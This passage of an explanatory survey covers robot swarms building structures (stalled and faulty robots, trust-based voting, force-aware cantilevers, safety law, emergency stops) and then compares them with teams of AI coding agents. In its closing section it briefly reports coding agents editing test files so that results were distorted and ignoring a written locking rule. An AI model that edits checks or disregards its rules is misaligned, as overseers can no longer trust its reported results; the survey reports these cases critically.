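chance = e<sup>*a*</sup> / (e<sup>*a*</sup> + e<sup>*b*</sup>)

where *a* is the score for contacts with robots at that place and *b* the score for contacts with walls. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points for robot contacts gives 88%. Moving robots meet all along the tunnel, but a stalled one causes repeated contacts at one place.

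A robot leaving the tunnel pushed the suspected obstacle with that probability. A robot entering went round it or turned back, because pushing would have moved the obstacle deeper into the tunnel. If a robot pushed for too long without success, it returned to its ordinary manoeuvres.

Over 30 minutes, robots with the map dug out nearly twice as many pellets as robots without it. In two of the three trials with the map, the stalled robot ended up less in the way, and in the third it did not fully block the tunnel. Robots without the map sometimes accidentally pushed the stalled robot further into the tunnel.

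Each method had only three trials, and the statistical test compares trials of the same method instead of comparing the two methods. The stalled robot was also completely dead, so it offered no active resistance. Aina and colleagues report that pushing does not work in a dead end and that crowding makes the method harder to use with more robots. On a raised structure, a push could also send the robot over the edge.

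### Robots that send false information

A robot may also mislead the others because its sensors are faulty or because someone has tampered with it. Engineers call both kinds Byzantine. *Swarm Oracle* (Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats them alike because the rest of the group often cannot tell them apart. For example, a robot with broken wheels looks the same as one that has stopped on purpose.

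In one experiment, 12 real robots had to agree on the colour of a marked object. Each began with the same number of reputation tokens and staked some on every report. A decision needed reports backed by two-thirds of the possible stakes, which at the start meant reports from eight robots. A threshold of ten would let three silent robots block every decision, while a threshold of six would let four false reports form a majority. With a threshold of eight, the group can still decide when four robots are silent, and four false reports can at most produce a tie. The group can therefore tolerate one-third untrustworthy robots, but at that limit a single accidental fault in another robot can change the result.

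In 160 physical trials with one to four attackers, the group rejected every false proposal the attackers made. Decisions took less than 50% longer with one or two attackers, but the delay rose sharply with three or four. In 400 longer simulations with four attackers, they gained control five times.

Reputation helps a group recover during a long job. Robots that support the majority gain tokens, and those that contradict it lose the tokens they staked. In the simulations, the average time to reach a decision fell from 6 to 3.7 minutes as the attackers lost influence. The robots keep the votes and tokens on a blockchain, a ledger that every robot has a copy of. This stops a robot from using the same tokens twice and ensures that every robot counts the same votes, although the votes themselves can still be wrong.

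Voting is one task in which more robots can make a group more reliable. As Pacheco and colleagues note, 12 robots can tolerate four faulty ones and 48 can tolerate 16. If each robot has an independent 10% chance of being faulty, the chance of having more faulty robots than the group can tolerate is about 1 in 230 for 12 robots and 2 in a million for 48. But a software fault shared by all the robots would make a group of any size fail.

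A robot with a good record may still misbehave later. *Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (2024) describes simulated robots that cooperated at first and later misused their reputation. When there were three or more of these robots, they collected more tokens than the honest robots.

The one-third limit is harder to enforce if robots can join during the job. In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) let robots vote to expel suspects, with removal requiring votes from at least half of the voters. New robots had to contribute either one or ten valid measurements before they could vote. In one simulation, a stream of untrustworthy newcomers joined 12 honest robots. When one measurement was enough, the newcomers voted out honest robots and took over. When ten were required, the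 newcomers made up as much as 80% of the group at times, but fell below one-third after the researchers stopped adding them. Honest robots also lost their places by mistake in these experiments. Tests with eight real robots showed a similar pattern, but with only one run per setting.

A group can survive an untrustworthy majority if it has evidence other than votes. In Kaminsky, Vékássy and colleagues' *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026), five honest robots had to agree on a direction while three malicious robots posed as nine. Voting methods can fail here because they identify outliers by comparison with the majority. Each honest robot instead examined every sender's radio signals, repeatedly scored the sender's trustworthiness between 0 and 1, and accepted the sender only when it was statistically confident that the average score was above one-half.

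Using the readings from 35 physical trials, this method excluded every malicious sender and always chose a safe direction. It needed about 40 readings per sender to classify all of them correctly. An earlier method, which trusted senders at first, let in about 70 malicious messages per trial and chose an unsafe direction every time. In simulations with 500 honest and 500 malicious robots, the new method accepted no malicious sender and needed about 91 readings. The method can use unreliable individual scores, but they must be better than chance. Radio signals can reveal one robot posing as several, but not a genuine robot that misreports a block because its sensor is dirty.

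None of these voting and trust experiments involved building, where a robot can do harm without sending a message. In the trials by Pacheco and colleagues, three or four attackers could block the object with their bodies, and no voting rule prevents that. A faulty builder can also misplace a block. Voting could help if several robots inspected a site before anyone built on it, but each inspection would take time and put another robot on the path.

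## Is the work safe for the structure and for people nearby?

While robots are building a bridge out from one bank, it is a cantilever, a structure supported at only one end. Before it reaches the other bank, its joints can snap or the whole structure can tip into the gap, even if the final design is sound and no robot has made a mistake. Human builders guard against this with scaffolding, anchors and foundations, but the robots would also have to be able to install these. TERMES structures mostly avoid the problem because every block rests on the ground or on another block.

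The robots also add weight to the structure. Suppose an unanchored structure overhanging a cliff weighs 100 kilograms, and its centre of mass is half a metre behind the edge. It tips when the robots' weight, multiplied by their distance beyond the edge, exceeds 100 × 0.5 = 50 kilogram-metres. One 10-kilogram robot reaches that limit five metres past the edge, and two side by side reach it at two and a half metres.

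### Judging stability from the joints

In *Towards Force-aware Robot Collectives for On-site Construction*, Melenbrink, Kassabian and colleagues (2017) note that earlier work on robot swarms generally ignored the forces on a structure. They propose that climbing robots measure these forces locally as they build, and present hardware for the force sensors and a climbing robot.

Follow-up simulations tested the idea on a flat, vertical truss of one-metre steel tubes, called struts, that meet at nodes to form triangles. The robots fetch struts from a supply node on the ground and try to build as far out over a cliff as possible. They exchange no messages, and each can read only the forces at the node where it stands.

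A joint in the simulation breaks if the torque, or turning force, on it exceeds 200 newton-metres. A strut weighs 4 kilograms, a node 2 and a loaded robot 10. A loaded robot at the end of one unbraced horizontal strut puts about 137 newton-metres on the joint, which holds. At the end of two such struts in a row, the robot puts about 334 newton-metres on the first joint and breaks it. Robots that ignored forces often broke the truss before it reached the cliff edge.

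Torque alone is a poor warning, because it also rises at safe joints as the truss grows. In one comparison, two joints carried 42 and 41 newton-metres. The first broke soon after a robot walked out on its strut, but the second was safe. The robots therefore use a ratio:

ratio = torque ÷ total force at the joint

A robot does not step onto a strut if the ratio of bending moment to force at the joint is above 0.1 metres. The ratio was 0.75 metres at the first joint and 0.02 metres at the second. A loose strut has a high ratio because its weight bends the joint, whereas in a well-braced truss most of the force runs along the struts.

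A second rule deals with toppling. Whenever a robot returns to the supply node, it compares the forces in the two struts that rise from that node, one leaning towards the gap and one away. If the forces are similar, the robot carries its next strut towards the gap. If they differ too much, it builds upwards or backwards to add a counterweight.

The simulations compared four kinds of behaviour on flat ground, with 100 trials of each.

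| Behaviour | How the trusses failed |
|---|---|
| Ignore forces | Joints broke, often early |
| Avoid unsafe struts | Toppled, or broke while tilting |
| Avoid unsafe struts and build backwards as often as forwards | Joints broke; none toppled |
| Avoid unsafe struts and build backwards when the forces are unbalanced | Joints broke; none toppled |

The last two reached about the same length, but the robots that responded to unbalanced forces were about a third faster and used about a quarter less material. In separate trials with the truss anchored to the ground, the truss reached twice as far when the robots avoided unsafe struts.

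On rough ground, all four methods were more likely to fail early. Trusses rocked or rolled onto another side, and struts snapped against bumps. This is a serious weakness because reacting to forces makes the most sense where nobody can survey the ground and plan ahead. The rules do not guarantee stability, and readings from a single supply node may never be enough to rule out toppling.

In trials with joints ten times as strong, larger groups built cantilevers of the same length in proportionally less time. But the simulation paused the robots after every step until the truss settled, whereas real robots that kept walking could shake it.

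### Cantilevers made of robots

Bray and Groß, in *Distributed Self-Assembly of Cantilevers by Force-Aware Robots*, use the robots themselves as building material, much as ants form bridges with their bodies. This belongs to the neighbouring field of self-reconfiguring robotics, but the danger of collapse is the same. Simulated square robots, ten centimetres wide, crawl along the structure and attach to it one after another. Each link between robots has a load score:

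*γ* = the larger of |*M*| ÷ *M*<sub>allowed</sub> and *F* ÷ *F*<sub>allowed</sub>

*M* is the bending load on the link, and *F* is the force pulling it apart, which counts as zero if the link is under compression. A link is critical when *γ* reaches 1. The limits are meant to be below the breaking strength, so a link should become critical before it breaks.

For the weakest links tested, *M*<sub>allowed</sub> is 13.9 newton-metres. Each robot weighs 19.3 newtons, so a row of three puts 8.7 newton-metres on the link at the wall, which gives a *γ* of 0.62. A fourth robot raises the load to 15.4 newton-metres and *γ* to 1.11.

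The next robot then has to strengthen the structure from below. According to standard beam theory, doubling a beam's height at one point cuts the greatest stress there to a quarter, if the load stays the same. If no link is critical, a new robot joins the tip. Otherwise it chooses a column at random, with a strong preference for those near overloaded links, and attaches underneath.

With weak links, even the best possible design needs 33 robots to reach 1.2 metres and 62 to reach 1.5 metres. When robots moved one at a time, they fell slightly short of the best possible length on average.

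Bray and Groß then let several robots move at once, releasing a new one every 4 to 14 time steps. The group finished much faster but reached slightly less far. At the shortest interval, about 70% of the robots were stuck in traffic so long that they attached wherever they were, but almost none did at intervals of ten steps or more. When links were weak, moving at the same time also pushed loads further above the allowed limits during construction, so the faster method needs a larger safety margin.

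The simulation ignores the forces caused by movement and the sagging of the structure. Bray and Groß also built four hardware modules with magnets and force sensors, which could not move by themselves. With two modules in a row, a warning light showed that the link at the wall was close to failure. A module placed underneath reduced the load on that link, and the row could then grow to three.

### What force readings miss

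A force reading measures the load on a joint but not the joint's strength, so a cracked joint may carry its usual load until it breaks. If a whole batch of connectors is weaker than the designers assumed, every robot will accept unsafe loads, and adding robots will not help. Force readings also cannot predict a gust of wind or soft ground, and neither set of simulations included supports that sink.

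Robots can also miss an overloaded link because they read the loads in only some links. In one run by Bray and Groß, the most heavily loaded link was inside the structure, where the next robot could not read it. The robot still strengthened the right area because a nearby link on the outside was also critical. Loads in neighbouring links tend to rise together, but this is less likely if one link is faulty.

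Force sensing therefore complements planning and inspection but cannot replace them. Before work starts, a planner can calculate the load at each stage, as WRAP does for robot arms. The robots' force readings can then show where the real structure differs from the calculation.

### What exists on real sites, and what is only planned

Several projects now aim to move from small models to parts of buildings. The European Innovation Council funds a group of them through a call that CORDIS, the European Commission's research portal, describes in *Towards autonomous robot collectives delivering collaborative tasks in dynamic unstructured construction environments*. Each project must simulate the intermediate stages of assembly, including any temporary supports, and define the system's operating states and the changes between them. It must also test how the robots cope with faults and uneven ground.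 The required demonstration takes place in a laboratory, so a project could meet all its goals without showing that its robots are safe on a working site.

Swift Build, a timber project that includes Foster + Partners, received €4 million. Its robots are to assemble each floor at ground level and then lift it to make room for the next one underneath, while drones look for problems from above. Stone-Ideas' *Foster + Partners’ SWIFT-BUILD system focuses on construction using robots and drones*, which is based on the firm's statement, says the robots will operate safely without constant human intervention, but this is an aim and the article gives no test results. RE+D Magazine's *Foster + Partners turns to robot “swarms” for construction* (2026) says the project will run from October 2026 to September 2029.

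According to the CORDIS description of Swift Build, all the robots work from stable ground, which should reduce the risk of falls. But the lifting units must support the unfinished building during every lift, so a fault in them could threaten the whole structure.

The University of Stuttgart leads two projects, each with about €4 million in funding and a planned start in November 2026. They were among eight chosen from 93 proposals, according to Interia's *Roboty zastąpią pracowników budowlanych*. In SCALAR, converted cranes will carry timber modules while mobile robots align them and screw them together, under a shared control system. COBRAS will use identical mobile robots to assemble space frames (light three-dimensional frameworks). Infobae's *En Alemania ya planean usar enjambres de robots para reemplazar a obreros* (2026) reports that these robots will have no central controller, and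 that a site could add or withdraw robots as the work requires.

The University of Stuttgart has some earlier work to build on, but that work is not evidence that the new systems are safe around people. *Open day at the Large-Scale Construction Robotics Laboratory* describes a demonstration of automated assembly by a modified spider crane and a tower crane at a research construction site. A dissertation, *Co-Design of Collective Robotic Construction Systems in Architecture*, shows teams of small mobile robots assembling and rearranging architectural structures.

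| Project | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|
| Swift Build | Multi-storey timber pavilion |
| SCALAR | Section of a multi-storey timber building, and new panels for an existing façade |
| COBRAS | Space frame assembled by a team of robots |
| SITEBOT | Laboratory building of about 5 × 5 × 2.5 metres |

SITEBOT, a Spanish-led project, combines two climbing robots, a drone and a mobile base. Its CORDIS description lists safety engineering and certified, explainable control among its goals. The British company All3 (2026) says one of its Mantis construction robots already works autonomously. In August 2026 the company began a 12-month project to make several work together on a live site.

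### Which safety rules apply

Rules for robots, machinery and building sites all apply to these projects, but none was written for groups of robots that build together. ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the application it is used in. The standard can cover an arm mounted on a mobile platform, but the platform's travel falls mainly under other standards, such as ISO 3691-4 for driverless industrial trucks. ISO 10218 does not cover flying robots, and a small robot that climbs on the structure it is building fits neither ISO 10218 nor ISO 3691-4 well.

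The 2025 edition incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people. One method is to stop the robot before a person can reach it. The minimum distance is

person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's stopping distance + allowances for reach and measurement error

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot moving at 1 metre per second. The robot travels 0.1 metres in the 0.1 seconds it takes to react, then 0.2 metres in the 0.4 seconds it takes to stop. The person walks 0.8 metres in that half second, so the distance is 1.1 metres plus the allowances. In a group, a person who backs away from one robot may step into the path of another. The formula also does not account for a beam that falls after the robot has stopped.

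In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It is binding, unlike the voluntary ISO 10218, and it explicitly covers autonomous mobile machines. These machines must either work in an enclosed, protected area or detect people and obstacles nearby. Where supervision is relevant, a supervisor must be able to stop the machine remotely or send it to a safe position, and the machine must not run while the supervisory function is inactive. If machines are designed to work together, the stop controls must also stop related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. Drones fall largely under aviation law.

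These duties are awkward for decentralised groups. TERMES robots coordinate through the blocks and need no radio link to build, but a supervisor would need some way to reach every robot. If the robots stop whenever they lose contact with the supervisor, a radio fault can halt the whole site, which reintroduces the single point of failure that decentralised control was supposed to remove. It is also unclear whether independent robots count as one assembly of machines, and whether adding ten more would require a new safety assessment.

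Construction law covers half-built structures. Under EU Directive 92/57/EEC, a competent person must supervise the erection of prefabricated components, and workers must be protected from a structure's temporary instability. Britain's Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015 similarly require all practicable steps to prevent collapse while work leaves a structure weak. These duties fall on people and companies, regardless of which machine places the parts.

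A contractor with a central plan can have an engineer check each stage in advance. If the robots choose the building order themselves, the engineer would have to show that the structure stays stable under every order their rules allow, or rely on monitoring that can halt the work before a collapse.

### When stopping is dangerous

An emergency stop normally either cuts the power at once or brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts it. The Machinery Regulation requires that stopping create no additional risk and that a machine not drop what it is holding. Grippers and lifting gear therefore need brakes or catches that hold without power. Even with these, stopping every robot is not always the safest response.

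| Situation | Danger if everything simply stops | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
| A drone is carrying a part | Both fall if the motors stop | Land in a clear area |
| Several units are lifting a floor | The floor tilts if they stop at different heights | Stop together and lock mechanically |
| An arm is supporting an unfinished arch | The arch collapses if the arm goes limp | Hold until props are in place |
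| Climbing robots are on a tilting truss | Their weight stays over the gap | Move back towards the support |

The first case could involve heavy loads. Schmitz's *EU Funding for Innovative Construction Robotics Using Aerial Robots* describes a drone-assembly project whose industrial partner makes aircraft that can carry up to 100 kilograms.

Designers therefore have to define a safe state for each stage of the work and decide who can trigger it. A worker beside a robot needs a button that stops that robot and any machine sharing its load. A supervisor needs a way to stop the whole group. A partially failed robot may report that it has stopped while its arm is still moving, so the supervisor also needs a view of the site that doesn't depend on the robots' reports.

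Even if robots place every part, people must still set the load limits, inspect joints, approve changes and recover stranded machines. According to CORDIS, operators in SCALAR are to move from physical assembly to continuous supervision. That protects them from some injuries but makes safety depend on how quickly they notice trouble. In the truss simulations, a structure could tilt for several hundred steps before it toppled, which might give a supervisor time to act, but a joint that snaps under a robot's weight may give no such warning.

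## Do the lessons hold for groups of software agents?

Groups of software agents now build large programs together, and they run into some of the same problems as construction robots. A software agent here is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop until it reports that a task is done. Several agents can share one repository, which stores a program's code and its earlier versions. Each agent edits this shared code and learns what the others have done by reading it. This is stigmergy, although software agents can also send each other messages.

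### The repository as a building site

Agents usually edit private copies of the code and then merge their changes into the main version. Git, the usual tool for this, reports a conflict when two agents have changed the same lines, but it doesn't check whether changes that merge without a conflict also work together when the program runs.

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) describes two agents changing a price service. One agent speeds up the service by storing each price that someone looks up, and makes the existing update function delete the stored copy. The other adds a function that changes many prices directly in the database. The two changes merge without a conflict, but afterwards the database can hold a new price of 80 while the service still returns the stored price of 100. The fault resembles the block placed on B before C was ready, because each piece is correct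 on its own and only the combination fails.

| | Building site | Code repository |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | One physical structure | Private copies that agents merge later |
| Typical harmful change | A block that creates a cliff | A changed function that other code still uses in its old form |
| Undoing a change | Robots may have to remove sound blocks first | Git restores the old version, but later code may depend on the new one |
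| Checking the work | Sensors and cameras | Automated tests |
| Communication | Often only through the structure | Code, shared files and messages in ordinary language |

Coding agents' work often overlaps. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a count of 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes) from coding agents. About 79% were open at the same time as another agent's. When the researchers merged 716 selected pairs, 167 (23%) had text conflicts. The sample deliberately included many pairs from different agent products, so 23% is not a general rate.

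### Two teams that stalled

In early 2026, 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. Nicholas Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The compiler was 100,000 lines long and could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

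No agent led the group. To claim a task, an agent added a small text file to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose another. This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, since each agent could take a different one. But the kernel was one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one would have. TERMES robots face a similar limit when a structure has only one path.

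Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, while the new compiler handled the rest. If the kernel then failed, the fault lay in the files the new compiler had handled, so different agents could work on different bugs. Late in the project, new features began to break old ones. Carlini added automatic tests to keep such changes out of the shared code, but new features and fixes still often broke something as the project neared the model's limits. *The Claude C Compiler*, by Willison, quotes a review by the compiler expert Chris Lattner, who compared the result to a "competent textbook implementation".

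Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, also began with agents of equal rank. Wilson Lin writes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents claimed tasks in a shared file, which had a lock so that only one agent could write to it at a time. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. Some kept the lock too long or failed while holding it, and others changed the file without taking the lock.

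Cursor then let agents read the file freely but rejected any update based on an outdated version. This was more robust, but agents now made small, safe changes and left the hard problems alone. What solved most of the trouble was a division of roles:

- Planners explore the code and create tasks, and can start sub-planners for particular areas.
- Workers each complete one assigned task without coordinating with other workers.
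- A judge decides at the end of each cycle whether the work should continue.

With this arrangement, hundreds of workers wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. Cursor also tried a separate integrator to control quality and resolve conflicts, but removed it because it created more bottlenecks than it solved. Lin's follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes a system for many thousands of agents. It also notes that Cursor expected imperfect code and did not intend the browser for outside use.

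Locks worked for Carlini's 16 agents but not for Cursor's 20, probably because Carlini's agents locked individual tasks, whereas Cursor's apparently all queued for the same file. Neither account is a controlled experiment. Lin also says that the wording of the instructions mattered more than the models or the surrounding software, so the planners may not explain all of the success. People can do the planning too. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes three engineers directing agents that produced about a million lines of code and 1,500 pull requests in five months.

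### Independent, central and mixed control

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five arrangements of agents across 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. Each arrangement had the same tools and budget of tokens, the units of text a model processes. Independent agents worked alone, and a program joined their answers without comparing them. Decentralised agents debated one another. In the centralised arrangement, an orchestrator divided the work and checked the results. The hybrid arrangement also had an orchestrator but allowed some direct contact between agents.

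In the software test, SWE-bench Verified, agents try to fix real reported faults in existing programs. Eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic attempted 20 faults in each arrangement. The third column below shows each arrangement's failure rate divided by the single agent's.

| Arrangement | Faults fixed | Relative failure rate | Error amplification in the logs, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
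| Single agent | 52.2% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 44.4% | 1.16 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 49.4% | 1.06 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 51.1% | 1.02 | 5.1 |
| Central | 50.6% | 1.03 | 4.4 |

The last column is an estimate, based on the agents' logs, of how much extra work their coordination failures caused. A value of 17.2 therefore does not mean 17 times as many failed tasks. Kim and colleagues put the increase in task failures at about 1.1 to 1.3 times. Arrangements in which something checks an agent's work before it enters the final answer do better on both measures, but the difference in failed tasks is far smaller than the difference in extra work.

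The type of task mattered more. Central control raised scores by 81% in financial analysis, where agents could study separate sources at the same time. In a crafting game that required steps in a fixed order, every group scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, a later version of the study, Kim, Gu and colleagues treat the single agent's score as the best predictor of whether adding agents will help. Once that score exceeds about 45%, more agents are unlikely to help. They call this a practical rule rather than a universal principle.

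Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) found some support for mixed control in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*. They gave five agents reasoning problems and varied how much of the work went to a central system and how much to a decentralised one. In five of six cases, at least one intermediate setting scored higher on average than both extremes, though no setting was best for every task. But they tested 13 intermediate settings and only two extremes, so an intermediate setting was more likely to score highest by chance.

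In these studies, the whole group had one goal. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) instead gave two agents separate requests from different developers. In contradictory pairs, both requests change the same code. For example, one developer wants a list sorted ignoring capitalization and the other wants it sorted in descending order. One program can do both, but two versions written separately conflict. In complementary pairs, the agents have to agree on how their parts connect. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests, over 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs.

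| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two at once, aware of each other | 26% | 60% |
| Two at once, free to exchange messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two at once, exchanging messages and shown both requests | 56% | 83% |

Six other combinations of model and software showed the same gap between one agent and two working at once. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) also reports that two models together did worse than one. Working in turn recovers most of the loss with almost the same number of tokens, but it gives up the speed of a group, since each of 100 agents would have to wait for the other 99.

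### Check an action before it changes shared work

The TERMES checks prevent bad placements. In *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, Muku (2026) tested a similar precaution. One agent changed an invoice program to store amounts in cents instead of dollars, under a new field name. A second agent, working from the old version, wrote code to add up the amounts. Their changes merged cleanly, but the total was broken unless the second agent had adapted to the first agent's change.

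Every run failed when the agents had no coordination or when the second agent received a vague warning that a teammate might be editing the file. When the agents had a plan before work began, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in all 15 runs, GPT-5-Codex in all five and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in three of five.

Besides its timing, the plan had the advantage of telling the second agent exactly what would change, which the warning did not. Xia and colleagues measured the effect of such information on tasks built around changes to real helper functions. Agents that knew nothing of the change produced code that failed after merging in 105 of 108 runs. A message describing the change rescued 82% of runs. But that message described a finished change, which agents working at the same time seldom have.

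In Muku's simulations of up to 32 agents editing one file, late warnings prevented no conflicts. Planning prevented all of them, which was almost guaranteed because it gave each agent separate files. It is harder to know in advance which files a task will involve, and in these tests a person supplied that information. Agents must also stay within their limits. All five that Muku checked did, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

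A check also has to cover the combined work. When Mediratta and colleagues let each of two agents run the tests for its own request, the pair satisfied both requests in 38% of contradictory cases, compared with 98% for a single agent with both sets of tests.

The case for acting early is weaker in software, because a team can merge changes in a trial copy, test the result and throw it away. A late check then wastes work but doesn't block a site. Even so, repair at the merging stage helped Claude Opus 4.8 little. When a model resolved conflicts between unaware agents, success on contradictory pairs rose from 14% to 16%. For open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, the same repair raised success from 9% to 19%, but letting the agents work in turn raised it to 60%. The larger gain comes from avoiding conflicts, as with the predictive local checks proposed for robots.

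### Keep changes reversible

Software differs most from foam blocks in how easily changes can be undone. Restoring an old version takes one command, whereas replacing a block in the middle of a structure can mean dismantling a quarter of it. Dependencies still limit what a team can undo. If ten later changes use a function, removing it breaks all ten, much as removing a low block undermines those above. Git also can't recall an email or recover customer data that a faulty program has deleted.

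Easy reversal also creates a new danger, because agents can undo good work. When agents took turns in the trials by Mediratta and colleagues, the second agent sometimes overwrote the first agent's code. The first request passed in 37% of runs when this happened, compared with 73% when the code survived.

Showing agents the edit history raised overwriting from 15% to 30% of hand-offs. Without the history, agents sometimes treated the earlier code as part of the existing program and built on it. When they could see the history, they often compared the earlier edits with their own request, treated them as failed attempts and replaced them. The history also made it easy for an agent to restore its own version on its next turn.

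A team therefore needs a way to undo changes and a rule about who may undo which ones. The rule could allow a change to be undone only if the result still passes the tests for everyone's requests, including the request that the change was made for.

### Watch for agents that are active but wrong

When a Cursor agent failed while holding the lock, the other agents treated its claim as valid and waited. A robot with dead motors and a working radio holds up a swarm in the same way. Agents that kept making small, safe changes were harder to spot, because the repository showed steady activity even though the project was making no progress.

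Central control does not remove this problem. *DynaHMRC* (2026) describes a team of robots directed by a language model that gave a wrong estimate of how much work was done. Every robot stood idle, and the team was slow to recover a missing object. Because the model directed all the robots, its one error affected the whole team.

Teams of software agents have better remedies than robot teams. A lock can expire after a set time, and a program can replace a stuck agent with a new one working in a clean copy of the code. Lin still has to restart agents periodically because they drift from their task or fixate on one part of it. But restarting an agent leaves its mistakes in the shared code, just as restarting a TERMES robot leaves a crooked block in place.

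Independent evidence is the stronger safeguard. Carlini could compare the new compiler with GCC, which already did the same job. Few projects have a finished equivalent, so most depend on tests, which cover only what someone thought to check. Adding more copies of one model is a poor substitute for independent evidence. The 16 agents all found the same kernel bug, and copies that behave so alike may also overlook the same faults.

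### Do not infer large-group behaviour from small trials

In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) tested groups of up to 1,024 agents with no orchestrator. Agents announced which task they were taking, shared findings and merged their own work. They had six hours to recreate existing programs without internet access, and their score was the share of tests the new program passed.

| Agents | Average over five programs | Pandoc, a document converter |
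|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 20.7% | – |
| 32 | 26.5% | – |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | – | 55.1% |

The gain with eight agents was 1.4 percentage points, so someone who stopped there might have concluded that extra agents hardly help. Extrapolating from the larger groups would overestimate the benefit of adding more agents, because the last eightfold increase on Pandoc added only about four points.

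How agents worked together also changed with group size. In a group of eight, agents settled overlapping claims between themselves. In a group of 128, they chose reviewers based on past experience and reused a merging procedure that two of them had agreed on. In a group of 1,024, several specialised in integrating other agents' work, and an agent with finished code could contact several of these specialists and use the first one that responded.

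Kim and colleagues had warned that beyond three or four agents, each would have too little capacity left for its own reasoning. In their trials with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. The two results are compatible, because Kim and colleagues divided a fixed budget among the agents, whereas each agent that Zhan and colleagues added brought six more hours of work. Zhan and colleagues therefore show that a large group can use extra computing power, but not that it does so efficiently. They also did not run an orchestrated group of the same size, so we cannot tell from their results whether agents work better as equals or under a planner at that scale.

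Larger groups also bring more combinations that can fail. Two agents form one pair, 16 form 120 and 1,024 form 523,776. Xia and colleagues add that some failures may occur only when three or more changes are combined, even if every pair works. Carlini found files that compiled correctly on their own but failed in pairs. Similarly, in the Kilobot trials, a group of ten robots stayed stable but a group of 1,001 never settled.

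Small trials can also make problems look more common than they are. The helper-function experiment had a 97% failure rate, but its tasks were designed to clash. When Xia and colleagues used pairs of real pull requests that people had already reviewed and merged, only one of 834 runs showed a failure caused by combining the changes. Review had probably removed most clashes from those pairs, so neither figure gives the failure rate in everyday work.

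### The case against the analogy

A sceptic can argue that the comparison with a building site misleads more than it helps. Software agents working on private copies avoid the crowding that slows climbing robots, and a crashed agent does not block a path with its body. Agents can also explain their plans and negotiate. Lin's experience supports some caution, since Cursor found that not all the methods it borrowed from distributed computing and human organisations worked for agents.

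Negotiation has so far helped agents less than one might expect. In the trials by Mediratta and colleagues, most conversations were about the right piece of code, and 59% of those about contradictory requests reached a concrete agreement. But agents left about a third of their messages unread, and read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit. Some pairs agreed on a sound design, but then each agent left the merging to the other. When both agents saw both requests, they usually assigned an owner to the disputed code, and the share of runs with conflicts fell from 67% to 18%. Agents can therefore use language to solve problems that TERMES robots have to avoid by rule, provided they know about the problems early enough.

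Other differences make software agents less predictable than robots. The TERMES proof assumes that every robot follows its rules. A language-model agent receives many of its rules as written instructions, which it may misread or ignore. Cursor's agents, for example, changed the shared file without taking the lock. An agent may also meet a goal in a way nobody intended. Carlini's agents could not make one part of the compiler's output small enough for Linux to start, so the compiler calls GCC for that step. In the study by Xia and colleagues, some agents edited test files, which distorted the results until the researchers discarded those edits.

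For this reason, the repository should enforce important rules wherever it can. Git rejected a second claim on a task whether or not Carlini's agents remembered the instruction. Similarly, preventing agents from editing tests is more reliable than asking them not to.

The analogy is strongest for dependencies between pieces of work and weakest for movement, crowding and repair. How much it helps depends on how often parallel changes clash before anyone reviews them, and Xia and colleagues call for records of work at that stage. To find out which of the robot lessons carry over, researchers could compare groups of equal agents with planned teams at several sizes, giving each group the same budget and one deliberately faulty agent.
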